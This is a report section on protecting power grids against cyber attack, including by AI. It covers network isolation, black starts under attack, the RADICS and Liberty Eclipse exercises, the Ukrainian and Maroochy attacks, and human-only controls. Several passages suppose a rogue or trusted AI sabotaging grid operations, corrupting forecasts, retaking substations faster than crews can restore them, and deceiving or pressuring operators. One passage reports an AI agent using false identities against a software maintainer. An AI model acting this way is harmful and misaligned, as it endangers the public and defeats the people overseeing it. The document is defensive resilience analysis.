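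Physical isolation, with no shared equipment, is the strongest option. A factory on one site may be able to manage it, but some of the organisations that most need isolation can't fully achieve it. A transmission company, for example, has substations spread over a region and may have to use a telephone company's lines to reach them. The guide tells such companies to treat those lines as potentially hostile and to encrypt everything they send, using a separate encryption device at each end. That should stop an attacker from reading or forging commands, but it can't stop one from cutting the line.

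Operators should also keep checking that the isolation holds. The guide suggests regularly testing whether the two networks can reach each other and alerting staff if they can. The test should run on equipment that the suspected attacker does not control, or the attacker may falsify the result.

### The Danish attacks of 2023

In May 2023 attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies within a few days. The details come from SektorCERT, a non-profit that helps protect Denmark's critical infrastructure. Forescout's *Clearing the Fog of War* describes two waves of attacks between 11 and 30 May, which SektorCERT's sensors detected quickly. At some companies the attackers reached the industrial control systems, and several companies responded by going into "island mode", according to Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical infrastructure*.

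News reports differ on what that meant. CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023) says the companies isolated themselves from the internet, while The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* says they disconnected from the main electric grid. The first version is more likely, because the attackers came in over data networks and leaving the electric grid would not have kept them out. An emergency plan that uses the phrase should specify which connection to cut.

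The attacks significantly disrupted the companies' operations, but ordinary Danes noticed nothing. This is only weak evidence that isolation works, since the attackers may never have tried to turn off the power. The way they got in is more instructive. SecurityWeek reports that they exploited flaws in Zyxel firewalls, the devices meant to keep intruders out. Many of the companies used the same product, and one set of flaws was enough to get into all 22 companies.

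### When the adversary is already inside

CI Fortify's planners expect that hostile actors may already have some access to OT networks when a crisis begins. Operators are therefore supposed to back up important files and practise replacing equipment and working manually, in case isolation fails.

Isolation still helps against an attacker who is already inside, because it cuts the attacker off from whatever they have planted. Malware that depends on outside instructions will no longer receive them. But isolation won't stop malware triggered by a timer or a drop in frequency, and it won't repair altered relay settings or corrupted backups.

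Isolation matters more against an AI attacker than against most others. The most capable AI models run on large clusters in data centres, far from any control network. If one of them is directing an attack, isolation stops it from seeing how operators respond and changing its plans. The malware left behind may still do damage, but it can only follow fixed instructions, so operators can study it, work around it and rebuild as they would after an ordinary fault. A smaller model running on a server inside the OT network could still adapt to some extent, though probably less skilfully. Before isolating, operators would therefore want to know which machines inside the boundary are powerful enough to run one.

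Isolation works less well if the adversary is an AI that the company itself installed. Suppose a utility uses an AI on its own servers to schedule generators. Cutting the outside links leaves the AI in place with the same access, but vendors can no longer inspect it and outside specialists can no longer compare its behaviour with what they see elsewhere. Isolation helps here only if it separates the AI from the equipment and the utility can operate without the AI.

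A government could also shut down the internet, or much of it, so that a rogue AI could no longer reach new targets. Officials would then not have to choose which systems to shut down, which was a problem for them in RAND's exercise. The shutdown would not stop an AI, or malware it had left behind, on private networks that keep running. It would also cut off every utility's external time, identity and vendor services at the same moment, whether or not the utility was ready. Utilities that had rehearsed months of isolation could probably keep going, but others might fail because of the shutdown, and their operators would then have to restart without the internet.

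## Restarting a grid while the attack continues

If isolation and islanding fail and a whole region loses power and cannot draw any from a neighbouring grid, its operators need a black start. An attacker who is still present can interfere with each step.

### From one small generator to a whole grid

Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, quotes the engineer Gary Seifert, who says that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 MW needs a smaller one to power it. A restart therefore begins small and grows:

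1. Operators start a black-start generator, often a hydroelectric unit or a small diesel.
2. They send its power along a cranking path, a chain of lines and substations that they have disconnected from everything else, to the next power station.
3. As the station's output rises, they connect customers in small blocks.
4. They start more stations in the same way, and the powered area becomes a growing island.
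5. Once two islands match in frequency and voltage and their currents are in step, operators close a line between them.

Young islands collapse easily because they have little inertia. Suppose an island on a 60 Hz grid has generators rated at 100 MW, with an inertia constant (H) of 3 seconds. If operators connect customers who draw 5 MW, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 0.05 / (2 × 3), or 0.5 Hz per second, and keeps falling until the generators raise their output. The same 5 MW would barely change the frequency of a grid that serves half a continent.

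The customers will probably draw more than 5 MW, too. After a long outage, heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners that normally run at different times all start together, which engineers call cold load pickup. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, model it with a surge that fades over time:

P(t) = P₀ × (1 + a × e^(−t/τ))

P₀ is the normal demand, a is the size of the initial surge and τ sets how quickly it fades. For homes in the morning, they use a = 1.33 and τ = 11.5 minutes. A block that normally draws 5 MW would start at 11.65 MW and still draw 7.8 MW ten minutes later. In the 100 MW island, the frequency would initially fall by almost 1.2 Hz per second. In about 0.6 seconds, it could reach 59.3 Hz, where relays in Texas begin to shed load.

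Stockton warns that a disturbance in a newly restarted island can disconnect the generators, including the black-start unit, and force operators to start over. He also notes that Spanish operators repeatedly tried and failed to join key islands in 2025, even without an attack. An attacker could therefore defeat a restart with a much smaller disturbance than it would need to black out a healthy grid.

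### A procedure with little practice behind it

According to Stockton, nobody has ever black-started any of the mainland United States' three large grids (the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections). Operators have black-started the far smaller grids in Puerto Rico and Hawaii, but without an attacker.

No blackout in the mainland United States has ever taken down a whole interconnection, so nobody can check estimates of how long a full restart would take. In 2003, enough of the eastern grid survived for operators to bring in power from outside the blacked-out area. Many customers had power back within hours, although more than two million in Michigan waited over two days. Spain and Portugal also had outside help, from France and Morocco, when they recovered from their blackout in less than a day. Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021, when severe cold disrupted gas wells,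 pipelines and power stations. Bill Magness, then head of the Texas grid operator, estimated that after a total collapse "it could be weeks" before power returned across the state. Stockton expects the two larger interconnections to take many weeks longer.

Utilities plan and train for black starts, and they use simulators to prepare alternatives in case an attacker blocks the main cranking path. *Enhancing Cyber-Resiliency of DER-based SmartGrid*, a 2023 survey, describes software that is faster than older methods at finding the best order for starting generators. This helps after a storm, but an adaptive adversary with a similar model of the grid could calculate the same order and attack the next station on the list.

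Batteries spread across the grid could make the starting points harder to target. The batteries would need grid-forming inverters, electronics that set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. Stockton thinks any benefit is years away, because operators don't yet know how to balance islands built this way and American utilities are installing the batteries more slowly than planners expected.

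### RADICS and the problem of trust

The most serious attempt to prepare for restarting a grid under attack was RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced $77 million for the programme in 2015 and ended it in 2020. Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island* gives its goal as restoring service within seven days of a major attack. DARPA designed the programme for a case in which the attack had already succeeded and the attackers were still inside the utilities' networks.

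Operators usually direct a restart from central control systems. *SUGAR-R* (2019), a paper from the programme, points out that a cyber attack can disable those systems or, worse, corrupt them. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) gives the example of a display that shows power at a dead substation, so nobody goes to restore it.

Operators also need to communicate to restart the grid, but communication networks need power. *Talking After Lights Out* (Janak, Chee and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency network that avoids this problem. Crews drive or fly small computers in weatherproof boxes to substations, where the boxes connect by radio, cable or power line to form a network separate from the internet. A substation device may join only after someone has inspected it and judged it healthy. Each box provides telephone, clock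 and name-lookup services, so the substation can keep working if it loses contact with the others. Because inspections can miss a compromised device, the network also monitors its own members for attacks.

Planning is slow without the central systems. DARPA says engineers could spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand from incomplete data. SUGAR, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, cut this work to seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. The version in *SUGAR-R* uses local measurements to check whether each step along a cranking path would keep the grid stable.

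### Plum Island, November 2018

RADICS held seven exercises. The first two took place in laboratories and most of the others on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island, New York. There, DARPA could run a small grid on live 13.2 kV lines without endangering anyone's power supply. The best-documented exercise ran from 1 to 7 November 2018 and involved more than 100 people.

In the scenario, a cyber attack had kept the region dark for a month, and the backup batteries at power stations and substations were empty. Operators from real utilities ran two fictional ones, Utility A and Utility B, each with its own control centre. They had a diesel generator and substations in trailers, and the energy secretary had ordered them to keep one "critical" building supplied whatever else happened. The building was a derelict laboratory with inflatable figures on top that danced while the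 power was on.

Utility B did not trust its computers, so it first sent workers to operate switches by hand, as Ukrainian utilities had done in 2015. Utility A had to build a cranking path to Utility B. According to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*, the teams had synchronised the two grids by the sixth day but were struggling to keep them stable.

A red team, hired to play the attackers, struck again whenever the operators seemed to be getting ahead. It had compromised some of the 40 or 50 circuit breakers. On the sixth day the organisers planned to release a data-wiping program, which forced participants to rebuild a substantial part of their network settings. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* reports that an attack knocked out one of the two utilities just after they had begun supplying the building together. The operators had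 to route power from the other, substation by substation. By the end of the seventh day they had restored power to the building, even though Utility B had lost its own power.

Some of the most useful tools measured the grid's physical behaviour directly instead of relying on the grid's own data, so false readings on the control network could not affect them. Seifert reported that remote monitoring showed the teams clearly where power was flowing. One team had a balloon that could detect the hum of live equipment from 500 feet up, but rain grounded it on the day reporters visited.

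The researchers also spent a whole day investigating an apparent attack that turned out to be an oddity in the grid's ordinary behaviour. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said that researchers on an island under attack become "pretty paranoid". A real attacker could exploit this by planting harmless anomalies, each of which might take the defenders hours to investigate.

Expert help was also scarce. The inventors of many of the tools had to come and adjust them, which meant waiting an hour or two for the ferry. Defense One notes that the wait could be days in a real blackout, when a few specialists would be travelling between many sites.

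The operators' success on day seven is poor evidence that a real restart would succeed. The red team automatically made its attacks harder when the defenders did well, so Defense One judged it "nearly foreordained" that the defenders would meet their goal by a narrow margin. The red team had also prepared about ten days of problems for a seven-day exercise and meant to keep some for the next one. This design suited DARPA, which wanted to find the limits of its tools. But a real attacker trying to keep the power off would not hold back attacks to keep the contest close.

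### From RADICS to Liberty Eclipse

By the sixth exercise, the island had three utilities, each with its own cranking path. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, said that some tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real restoration (Roehrs, 2020, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*).

The last exercise, in October 2020, took five days, and many people joined remotely because of the pandemic. Volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools without the researchers doing it for them, which was progress on the shortage of experts. DARPA reported that the tools could catch threats on the test grid, but responders still had no good way to see what an infected grid device was doing and repair it.

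The Department of Energy was a partner in the 2018 exercise, under the name Liberty Eclipse, and now runs its own annual series on the same island. Huffman (2026), in *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island*, dates the first full-scale exercise in the series to 2022. Six utilities took part in October 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024). The 2025 exercise was larger, with over 250 participants according to the department's *Powering Resilience* (2025), or more than 300 on the island according to Huffman, writing for Idaho National Laboratory. Three teams defended live substations against five days of continuous attacks. Their opponents ranged from noisy amateurs to skilled intruders who tried to stay hidden.

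These exercises train people and don't produce a score. The red team and the defenders discuss the attacks together, and the Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse* page calls the setting low-stress and "no-fault". This is probably the best way to teach, but it leaves no public record of how often a restart fails. Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* (2024), a summary of a conference talk, mentions gaps in how teams carry out good plans under pressure. The test grid is also small, with about a dozen substations according to NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall*. The Department of Energy describes the attackers as human, so the exercises don't measure how quickly an AI system could undo repairs.

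### A race between repair and attack

This speed matters because repaired equipment may not stay repaired. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020), an account by a RADICS participant, says that a cleaned component could become reinfected almost immediately if operators connected it to one that was still infected.

Suppose an attack has disabled 300 sites, and 20 crews can each restore one site every two hours, including travel. Together they restore 10 sites an hour and finish in 30 hours. If the adversary retakes r sites an hour, the crews gain only 10 − r sites an hour, and the restart takes 300 / (10 − r) hours.

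| Sites retaken per hour | Time to restore all 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 hours |
| 5 | 60 hours |
| 9 | 300 hours |
| 10 or more | Never |

The delay grows slowly at first, then very quickly. At nine sites an hour, the restart takes twelve and a half days, longer than most emergency power would last. Stockton reports that some water systems store enough diesel for seven to nine days, and many other facilities for only a few.

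The adversary may also retake sites faster as more become available to attack. If each restored site stays clean for 20 hours on average, the crews stop making progress at 200 sites, because the adversary is then retaking 10 an hour. After ten hours the crews would hold about 79 sites, compared with 100 without an attack. This shortfall would look like an ordinary delay, so operators might not realise for some time that they could never finish. Holding all 300 sites would require each one to stay clean for more than 30 hours on average.

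An AI attacker could be fast enough to win this race. In Booz Allen's mock factory, one model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the outer defences to the control zone. At that pace, three copies would retake about 11 substations an hour, slightly faster than 20 crews could restore them. Real substations may be much harder to retake, especially after crews have changed the passwords. But an attacker with enough computing power can add copies of a model much faster than a utility can train another crew.

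The best answer is to stop the adversary from retaking sites. Most circuit breakers refuse remote commands once a technician sets them to local control, according to T&D World. If crews cut off remote control at every site they restore, the adversary can't retake any and the restart takes 30 hours again. If this step added half an hour to each visit, the restart would still take only 37.5 hours. Against an adversary that would otherwise retake five sites an hour, the step saves time as long as it adds less than two hours per site.

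Crews have to do this before they reconnect a site. Weiss warned that participants who restored network links without securing them as they went were "inviting even more problems". However, a site that doesn't respond to the attacker's commands doesn't respond to its own control room either. Someone has to go there whenever operators need to open or close a line, and twenty crews cannot stand by at 300 substations.

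### Corrupted forecasts

Crews could secure every site and still fail if the restart plan were wrong. Operators need to predict how much power each block of customers will draw, and some researchers propose using AI forecasts. Chao and colleagues simulated an attack that corrupted such forecasts. They used a standard model of a local network with 123 nodes, which the plan divided into four microgrids and restored in stages. The forecasts were wrong at seven nodes.

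The plan failed in three of the four microgrids, at stages where total demand was only 6 to 22 kW above the forecast, an error of less than 1%. One of those microgrids had survived an error of about 3% at the previous stage, when its generators could raise their output more. At the stage where it failed, a limit on how quickly they could raise output prevented them from meeting a similar excess in kilowatts.

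Failure here means that, in the model, the planned stage could not run within its limits. It does not show that a real network would have collapsed, since operators might notice the extra demand and disconnect a few customers. A forecast that nobody had tampered with could also easily be wrong by 1% after a blackout, so the result reflects how little slack the plan had as much as it reflects the attack. An attacker, however, can choose where and when the error occurs. A trusted forecasting AI that was working against the operators could do the same without breaking into anything.

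Chao and colleagues recommend keeping spare generation available at every stage and planning for a range of possible demand. Operators could also connect smaller blocks and measure what each one draws before adding the next. Both approaches slow the restart, but they work whether the error comes from an attacker, a faulty model or the weather.

### When the equipment is gone

Crews can restore a site in two hours only if its equipment still works. *Enhancing Cyber-Resiliency of DER-based SmartGrid* distinguishes restoring power, which should take hours, from fully repairing the infrastructure, which takes days or weeks. Replacing destroyed equipment can take even longer. The hardest items to replace are large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and local networks. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers usually build them to order,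 and a spare from one site may not fit another.

Suppose the attack on 300 sites also destroys the transformers at ten of them, and the utilities own four suitable spares. The crews can restore the other 290 sites in 29 hours. Four more can return to service once heavy transport has delivered the spares and specialists have installed them. The last six must wait for a factory to build new transformers, and extra crews will not shorten that wait.

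How much those six transformers matter depends on where they are. The N-1 rule means a grid should cope with the loss of any one transformer, but an attacker could choose six that back each other up. Operators might then have most of their grid running and still be unable to supply a particular city, or they might have lost the only good cranking path to a large power station.

Destroying equipment also removes the attacker's need to keep its access. An adversary that retakes substations needs access for as long as it wants the outage to last, and operators can end the outage by locking it out. Once the attacker has destroyed a transformer, locking it out does not restore power. Utilities can shorten the wait for a replacement by buying spares in advance and agreeing on designs that fit several sites. Protection that disconnects a transformer before it suffers permanent damage helps most,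 but it has to keep working even when the attacker controls the computers around it.

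## Manual operation and controls only a person can move

When a crew sets a circuit breaker to local control, someone has to walk up to it to close it. This is human-only actuation, meaning only a person on the spot can move the control. Hand-operated switches and valves are other examples. An AI system that had taken over a utility's entire network still couldn't move such a control. It would have to get a person to move it, or stop people from reaching it.

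### Switches and approval screens

Many systems that keep "a human in the loop" offer much less protection than a control only a person can move. Typically, the system displays "Close breaker 14?", waits for an operator to click and then sends the command. The click only changes a value in a computer, and a program determines which command is sent. An attacker who controls that computer can send the command without the click, or display the prompt for breaker 14 and close breaker 41 instead.

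After a cyber attack caused a blackout in Ukraine, E-ISAC (the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information) and SANS (a security training institute) suggested in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) that control software should ask operators to confirm commands, and that each workstation should control only part of the grid. They expected attackers to respond by bypassing the workstation and sending commands straight to the equipment. Equipment that accepts commands only from authorised computers would make this harder, but an attacker might take over one of those computers.

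Some physical switches also depend on software. If turning a switch to "local" breaks the circuit that carries remote commands, no remote command can arrive. If it only signals a computer inside the device to ignore those commands, altered software could still carry them out. The two kinds of switch can look identical from the front, and they behave identically in a test as long as the software is unaltered, so a utility has to check the wiring.

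A control can be human-only in one direction. Relays have to open breakers in about a tenth of a second, so opening must stay automatic, but closing can usually wait for a person. If only a person can close breakers, an attacker could still cut off customers but couldn't reconnect a damaged line or join two islands of the grid that were out of step.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. E-ISAC and SANS call these the first publicly acknowledged cyber attacks to cause power cuts. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They locked the operators out of their workstations and used the operators' own screens to open circuit breakers at 27 or more substations. They struck all three companies within half an hour.

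Much of the attack targeted the recovery. The attackers ruined the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators couldn't have reconnected customers remotely even if they had regained control of their workstations. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, adds that they interfered with the backup power for a telephone exchange, which made it much harder for responders to talk to each other.

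None of this affected the manual controls at the substations. The companies sent engineers to operate them, and customers had power again within about six hours. Behr and Sobczak (2016) point out in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. A utility that had replaced such controls with digital ones might have had no quick way to recover.

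Remote control took much longer to return. On 25 February 2016, two months after the attack, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the companies were still running their networks in a constrained mode.

This is good evidence that manual controls can defeat an attack on remote ones, but the conditions were favourable. The rest of Ukraine's grid still had power, so the crews didn't need a black start. The attackers had damaged communication equipment but no transformers, and they didn't keep attacking the substations while the crews worked. E-ISAC and SANS describe the attackers as "co-adaptive" because they varied their methods between the three companies. They also warn that attackers might deliberately make the next attack different to upset the defenders' plans.

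### Ukraine, December 2016

Almost a year later, on 17 December 2016, malware opened every circuit breaker in a transmission station north of Kyiv. About a fifth of the city's residents lost power, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). This time the malware ran automatically. Operators restored power in about an hour, which seemed a poor result for such elaborate malware.

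*New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) describes a theory from Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, that the blackout was only the first step. In his account, the attackers expected engineers to hurry to re-energise the station by hand, and tried to disable its protection relays first. An overload during the restart could then have destroyed a transformer or a line, causing outages of weeks or months and possibly injuring workers. Sergio Caltagirone, who directed threat intelligence at Dragos, said that the victim's response is what ultimately causes the harm.

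The main evidence is the order of events, which Dragos reconstructed from the grid operator's network logs. The malware first opened the breakers. About an hour later the attackers disabled the station's computers, so staff could no longer monitor its digital systems. They tried to disable four relays only after that, using a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in 2015 but many utilities had not patched. Because the breakers were already open, disabling the relays did not extend the blackout, and the loss of protection would matter only when someone restored the power.

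The attempt failed because the malware sent its commands to the wrong network addresses, probably because the attackers made a mistake. The operators may also have been too quick for the attackers, restoring power at about the time the computers were being disabled. Even a successful attack on the relays might have done no damage, because the station may have had backup relays. Dragos didn't have complete information about the station's safety systems.

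The attackers' intention is still an inference. Dragos calls it only the "most-likely" one, and it got the logs from a government body it declined to name. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a survey of standards and research, interprets the attack differently, as an attempt to cause an outage and then disable the tools needed to end it. In that case, the attackers targeted the relays because they were among those tools, and any damage would have been a side effect.

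Slowik's reading seems to fit the relay attack better. A disabled relay doesn't stop an engineer from closing a breaker by hand, but it makes doing so more dangerous. However, the malware was so unreliable that not every step it took is good evidence of a plan. Salazar, Castro and colleagues ran it in a simulated substation for *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, and UC Santa Cruz reports that they found many bugs and that it worked on only some equipment. The wrong addresses could easily have been another mistake.

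If Slowik is right, this is the closest known case of an attacker trying to exploit a recovery. Engineers had defeated the 2015 attack by restoring power by hand, and on his account the attackers a year later were counting on them to do it again. The attackers couldn't control what the engineers did, but they could try to hide from them that closing a breaker had become dangerous.

Before restoring power, engineers can test each relay by feeding it a test current and checking whether it orders its breaker to open. Reading the relay's own status report is quicker but less reliable, because Salazar and colleagues expect future malware to run inside such devices and report to operators that everything is normal. Testing also keeps customers without power for longer, and an adversary benefits if a utility skips it under public pressure.

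### Maroochy Shire, 2000

People also run tests only if they suspect a problem. In February 2000 the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms didn't reach the central computer, and pumping stations lost contact with it. The staff blamed installation errors, which was reasonable for a new system with 142 pumping stations.

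*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes the real cause. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for a contractor, then resigned and failed to get a job with the council. He drove around the district on at least 46 occasions, sending false radio commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

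Suspicion grew when the settings kept changing after engineers had reinstalled all the software. An investigator named Yager recorded the radio traffic and traced the bad messages to pumping station 14. He went there and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed the station's number to 3, so that any message from "station 14" had to be false. On 16 March, five weeks after the faults began, he blocked the false messages for a while. The intruder switched to another station's number and briefly shut Yager's computer out of the network.

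The faults stopped only when police arrested Boden, who had the radio and computer in his car, on 23 April. At his trial he argued that equipment failures or council staff could have sent some of the messages. Staff had sent a few odd ones while trying to repair the damage, so the recovery work had made the evidence harder to interpret.

A trusted AI that schedules pumps or generators would have a similar advantage, because it would know the system well and its sabotage could look like poor tuning. The Maroochy engineers learned most when the trouble came back after a repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start with a 1% suspicion of sabotage. After a clean reinstallation, trouble returns 5% of the time if the cause is an ordinary fault and 90% of the time if it is sabotage. Their suspicion should rise to about 15% after the first return and 77% after the second. This assumes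 that an ordinary fault's chance of surviving a repair doesn't depend on whether it survived the last one, though some stubborn faults survive every repair. A clever saboteur could also stop for a while after each repair to avoid suspicion.

### Persuading the person at the switch

An adversary that can't operate a switch may be able to talk someone into operating it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

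Unlike donors, control room staff have training, written procedures and colleagues to ask, and they know that a mistake could kill someone. The study therefore doesn't show how often an AI could persuade an engineer to close the wrong breaker. But during a blackout the engineer may be tired, short of information and eager to hear that it is safe to restore power. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 in which an AI agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

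One refusal may not be enough if the adversary can ask many people. Suppose 20 crews are working at different substations and each has a 5% chance of believing a false instruction. The chance that at least one believes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An AI could talk to all 20 crews at once and use what it learns from the first refusals in the remaining conversations.

A fixed rule makes a crew harder to persuade. If no crew may close a breaker until it has tested the relay, even an excellent argument for skipping the test is a reason for suspicion. But real restarts often require improvisation. Spanish operators used power stations outside their plan in 2025, and a crew that refused every unusual instruction would have slowed them down. Utilities could allow changes to the order of work while making a few safety checks compulsory.

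### Whether people can still do the work

Automation has removed many of the jobs that manual operation requires. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes at least four employees, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. Fifty important substations would need about 250 employees who know the equipment. A utility could find that many people for a few days by cancelling leave and borrowing staff, but finding them for two months would be much harder. The Ukrainian companies spent at least that long in a constrained mode.

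In March 2019, ransomware locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which refused to pay. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019) reports that the attack hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Production lines switched to manual operation, and some plants brought back retired workers who remembered the older methods. The company survived, but it depended partly on skills that its current staff no longer had, and fewer retired workers with those skills may be available in another ten years.

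The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then expect the same people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators have had little practice, and they face the unusual cases that the designers couldn't automate. They may therefore need more training as the automation becomes more reliable. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned before automation, which their successors won't have had the chance to learn.

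*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports evidence of skill loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

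AI assistance may also stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

It is unclear how well these results apply to grids. The Polish doctors were still examining patients regularly, whereas a control engineer might go years without running a substation by hand. But moving a switch is much easier than finding a small growth. The harder skill is probably knowing which switch to move next when the usual displays are blank.

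Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also warned that a simulator can't reproduce faults its designers don't know about. An attack designed to surprise the operators would probably be such a fault, so exercises need opponents who invent new problems, as the red team did on Plum Island.

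### Tasks that are too fast for people

Even a skilled and well-staffed crew cannot help if it has no time to act. The table gives approximate times for some tasks in protecting and restoring a grid.

| Task | Time available | Suitable for human-only control? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | A tenth of a second | No |
| Shedding load in Texas, with frequency falling by 1 Hz per second | 1.8 seconds | No |
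| Controlling the final voltage rise in Spain in 2025 | A minute and a half | No, unless operators act on earlier signs |
| Readjusting the grid after losing a line | Half an hour | Only if someone is already on site |
| Re-energising a substation in a black start | Minutes to hours | Yes |

The blackout in Spain was probably harder to prevent because a person had to reconnect the shunt reactors. Automatic switching would have been faster, but an attacker could exploit it with false voltage readings. Designers could reduce that risk by letting the automatic system connect reactors quickly while limiting how many it can disconnect at once.

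Some nuclear regulators deal with this problem by expecting a plant to stay safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action. This gives operators time to work out what has happened before they intervene. Most of a grid's automatic protections must act sooner than that, but many steps in a restart can wait 30 minutes. A mistaken restart can also do more lasting damage than a delayed one, as the 2016 attack might have shown.

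Human-only control also lengthens outages on ordinary days. Suppose a utility has 200 faults a year, each of which cuts off 1,000 customers, and sending a crew takes an hour longer than closing the breaker remotely. Making every closure manual would add 200,000 customer-hours of outages a year. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most about 1.35 million customer-hours of outages (225,000 customers for six hours). Manual closing would add that much outage time about every seven years, even without an attack.

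It therefore makes sense for most utilities to use remote control normally and switch to local control in an emergency. E-ISAC and SANS recommend preparing to shut off whole sections of the control network so that only manual operation remains. But someone has to notice the attack first, which took weeks at Maroochy. Permanently allowing only a person to close a connection may be worth the extra outages for the few connections where a wrong closure could destroy equipment that takes years to replace.

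### Two-person rules, call-backs and independent instruments

Armed forces have long required two people to act together before anyone can use a nuclear weapon. A utility could apply the same rule to its most dangerous controls by fitting them with two keys that have to be turned by hand at the same time and are too far apart for one person to reach both. Two approvals on a screen would not ensure that a person is operating the controls, because an attacker with two stolen passwords can supply both.

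A second person helps most when they have separate information. Suppose an adversary has a 20% chance of deceiving the first engineer. If the second engineer judges independently and is just as easy to deceive, the chance of deceiving both is 4%. But if both are looking at the same false display, and the second hears the first say that everything is fine, the second might go along 80% of the time. The chance of deceiving both is then 16%, so requiring a second engineer helps very little. It would help more if one engineer read the control room's display and the other read a meter at the substation.

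Two-person rules also give an adversary a way to cause delay. If each engineer independently refuses 10% of genuine orders by mistake, both will approve a genuine order only 81% of the time. An adversary can delay an order by making just one of them doubt it. It is usually better to require two people to restore power but let either of them stop the work. An adversary could still provoke needless stops, but it is easier to resume work than to replace a burnt-out transformer.

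A call-back check protects against false orders. An engineer who receives an order by telephone hangs up, finds the control room's number on a printed list and calls back. This defeats an AI that imitates a manager's voice, unless the AI also controls the telephone exchange and can redirect the call. The check doesn't work if the telephones are down, as some were in Ukraine in 2015. Crews could instead carry sealed lists of codes, each valid for one order, which would work over any radio. A caller who guessed a random four-digit code would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. An attacker who can listen in may learn a code, but only after it has been used.

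Both methods confirm who gave the order, but not whether it is safe. A manager who has been looking at false readings will confirm a dangerous order in good faith. To detect false readings, people need an instrument with its own sensor, power supply and display, like some of the tools DARPA tested on Plum Island.

Frequency is the easiest quantity to check this way. If the control system reports 48.9 Hz, an engineer can check that by plugging a cheap meter into any socket on the same grid. Voltage is local, so checking it requires an instrument at the right substation. Checking a relay requires test equipment and someone who can use it. These instruments let a crew make its own decisions during a restart. They can't help with load shedding or a faulty line, where the equipment has to act correctly before anyone can read a meter.

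## Physical separation and safety devices without software

Equipment that must act before anyone can read a meter needs other protection against false commands and readings. Its owners can put barriers between it and an attacker, or choose equipment that takes no commands. The table ranks five protections from weakest to strongest by what a remote adversary would need to defeat them.

| Protection | What a remote adversary needs | What it stops | What still gets through |
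|---|---|---|---|
| Software settings on shared equipment | Administrator rights on that equipment | Mistakes and unskilled intruders | Anyone who can change the settings |
| A separate network | One device with a connection to both networks | Direct access from the office or the internet | Suppliers' links, shared routers, maintenance laptops |
| A one-way data link | Another way in | Every command sent against the link's direction | Laptops, memory sticks and updates that people carry in |
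| Separate hardware with no outside connection | Something or someone to carry the attack inside | All remote commands | Infected laptops and updates, tampering by suppliers or staff |
| A device with no software | A person at the device, or a way to gain from its normal operation | False commands and false readings | Wear, poor maintenance, sabotage by hand |

The ranking only applies to routes that a protection actually covers, and owners often overlook one.

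### Poland, December 2025

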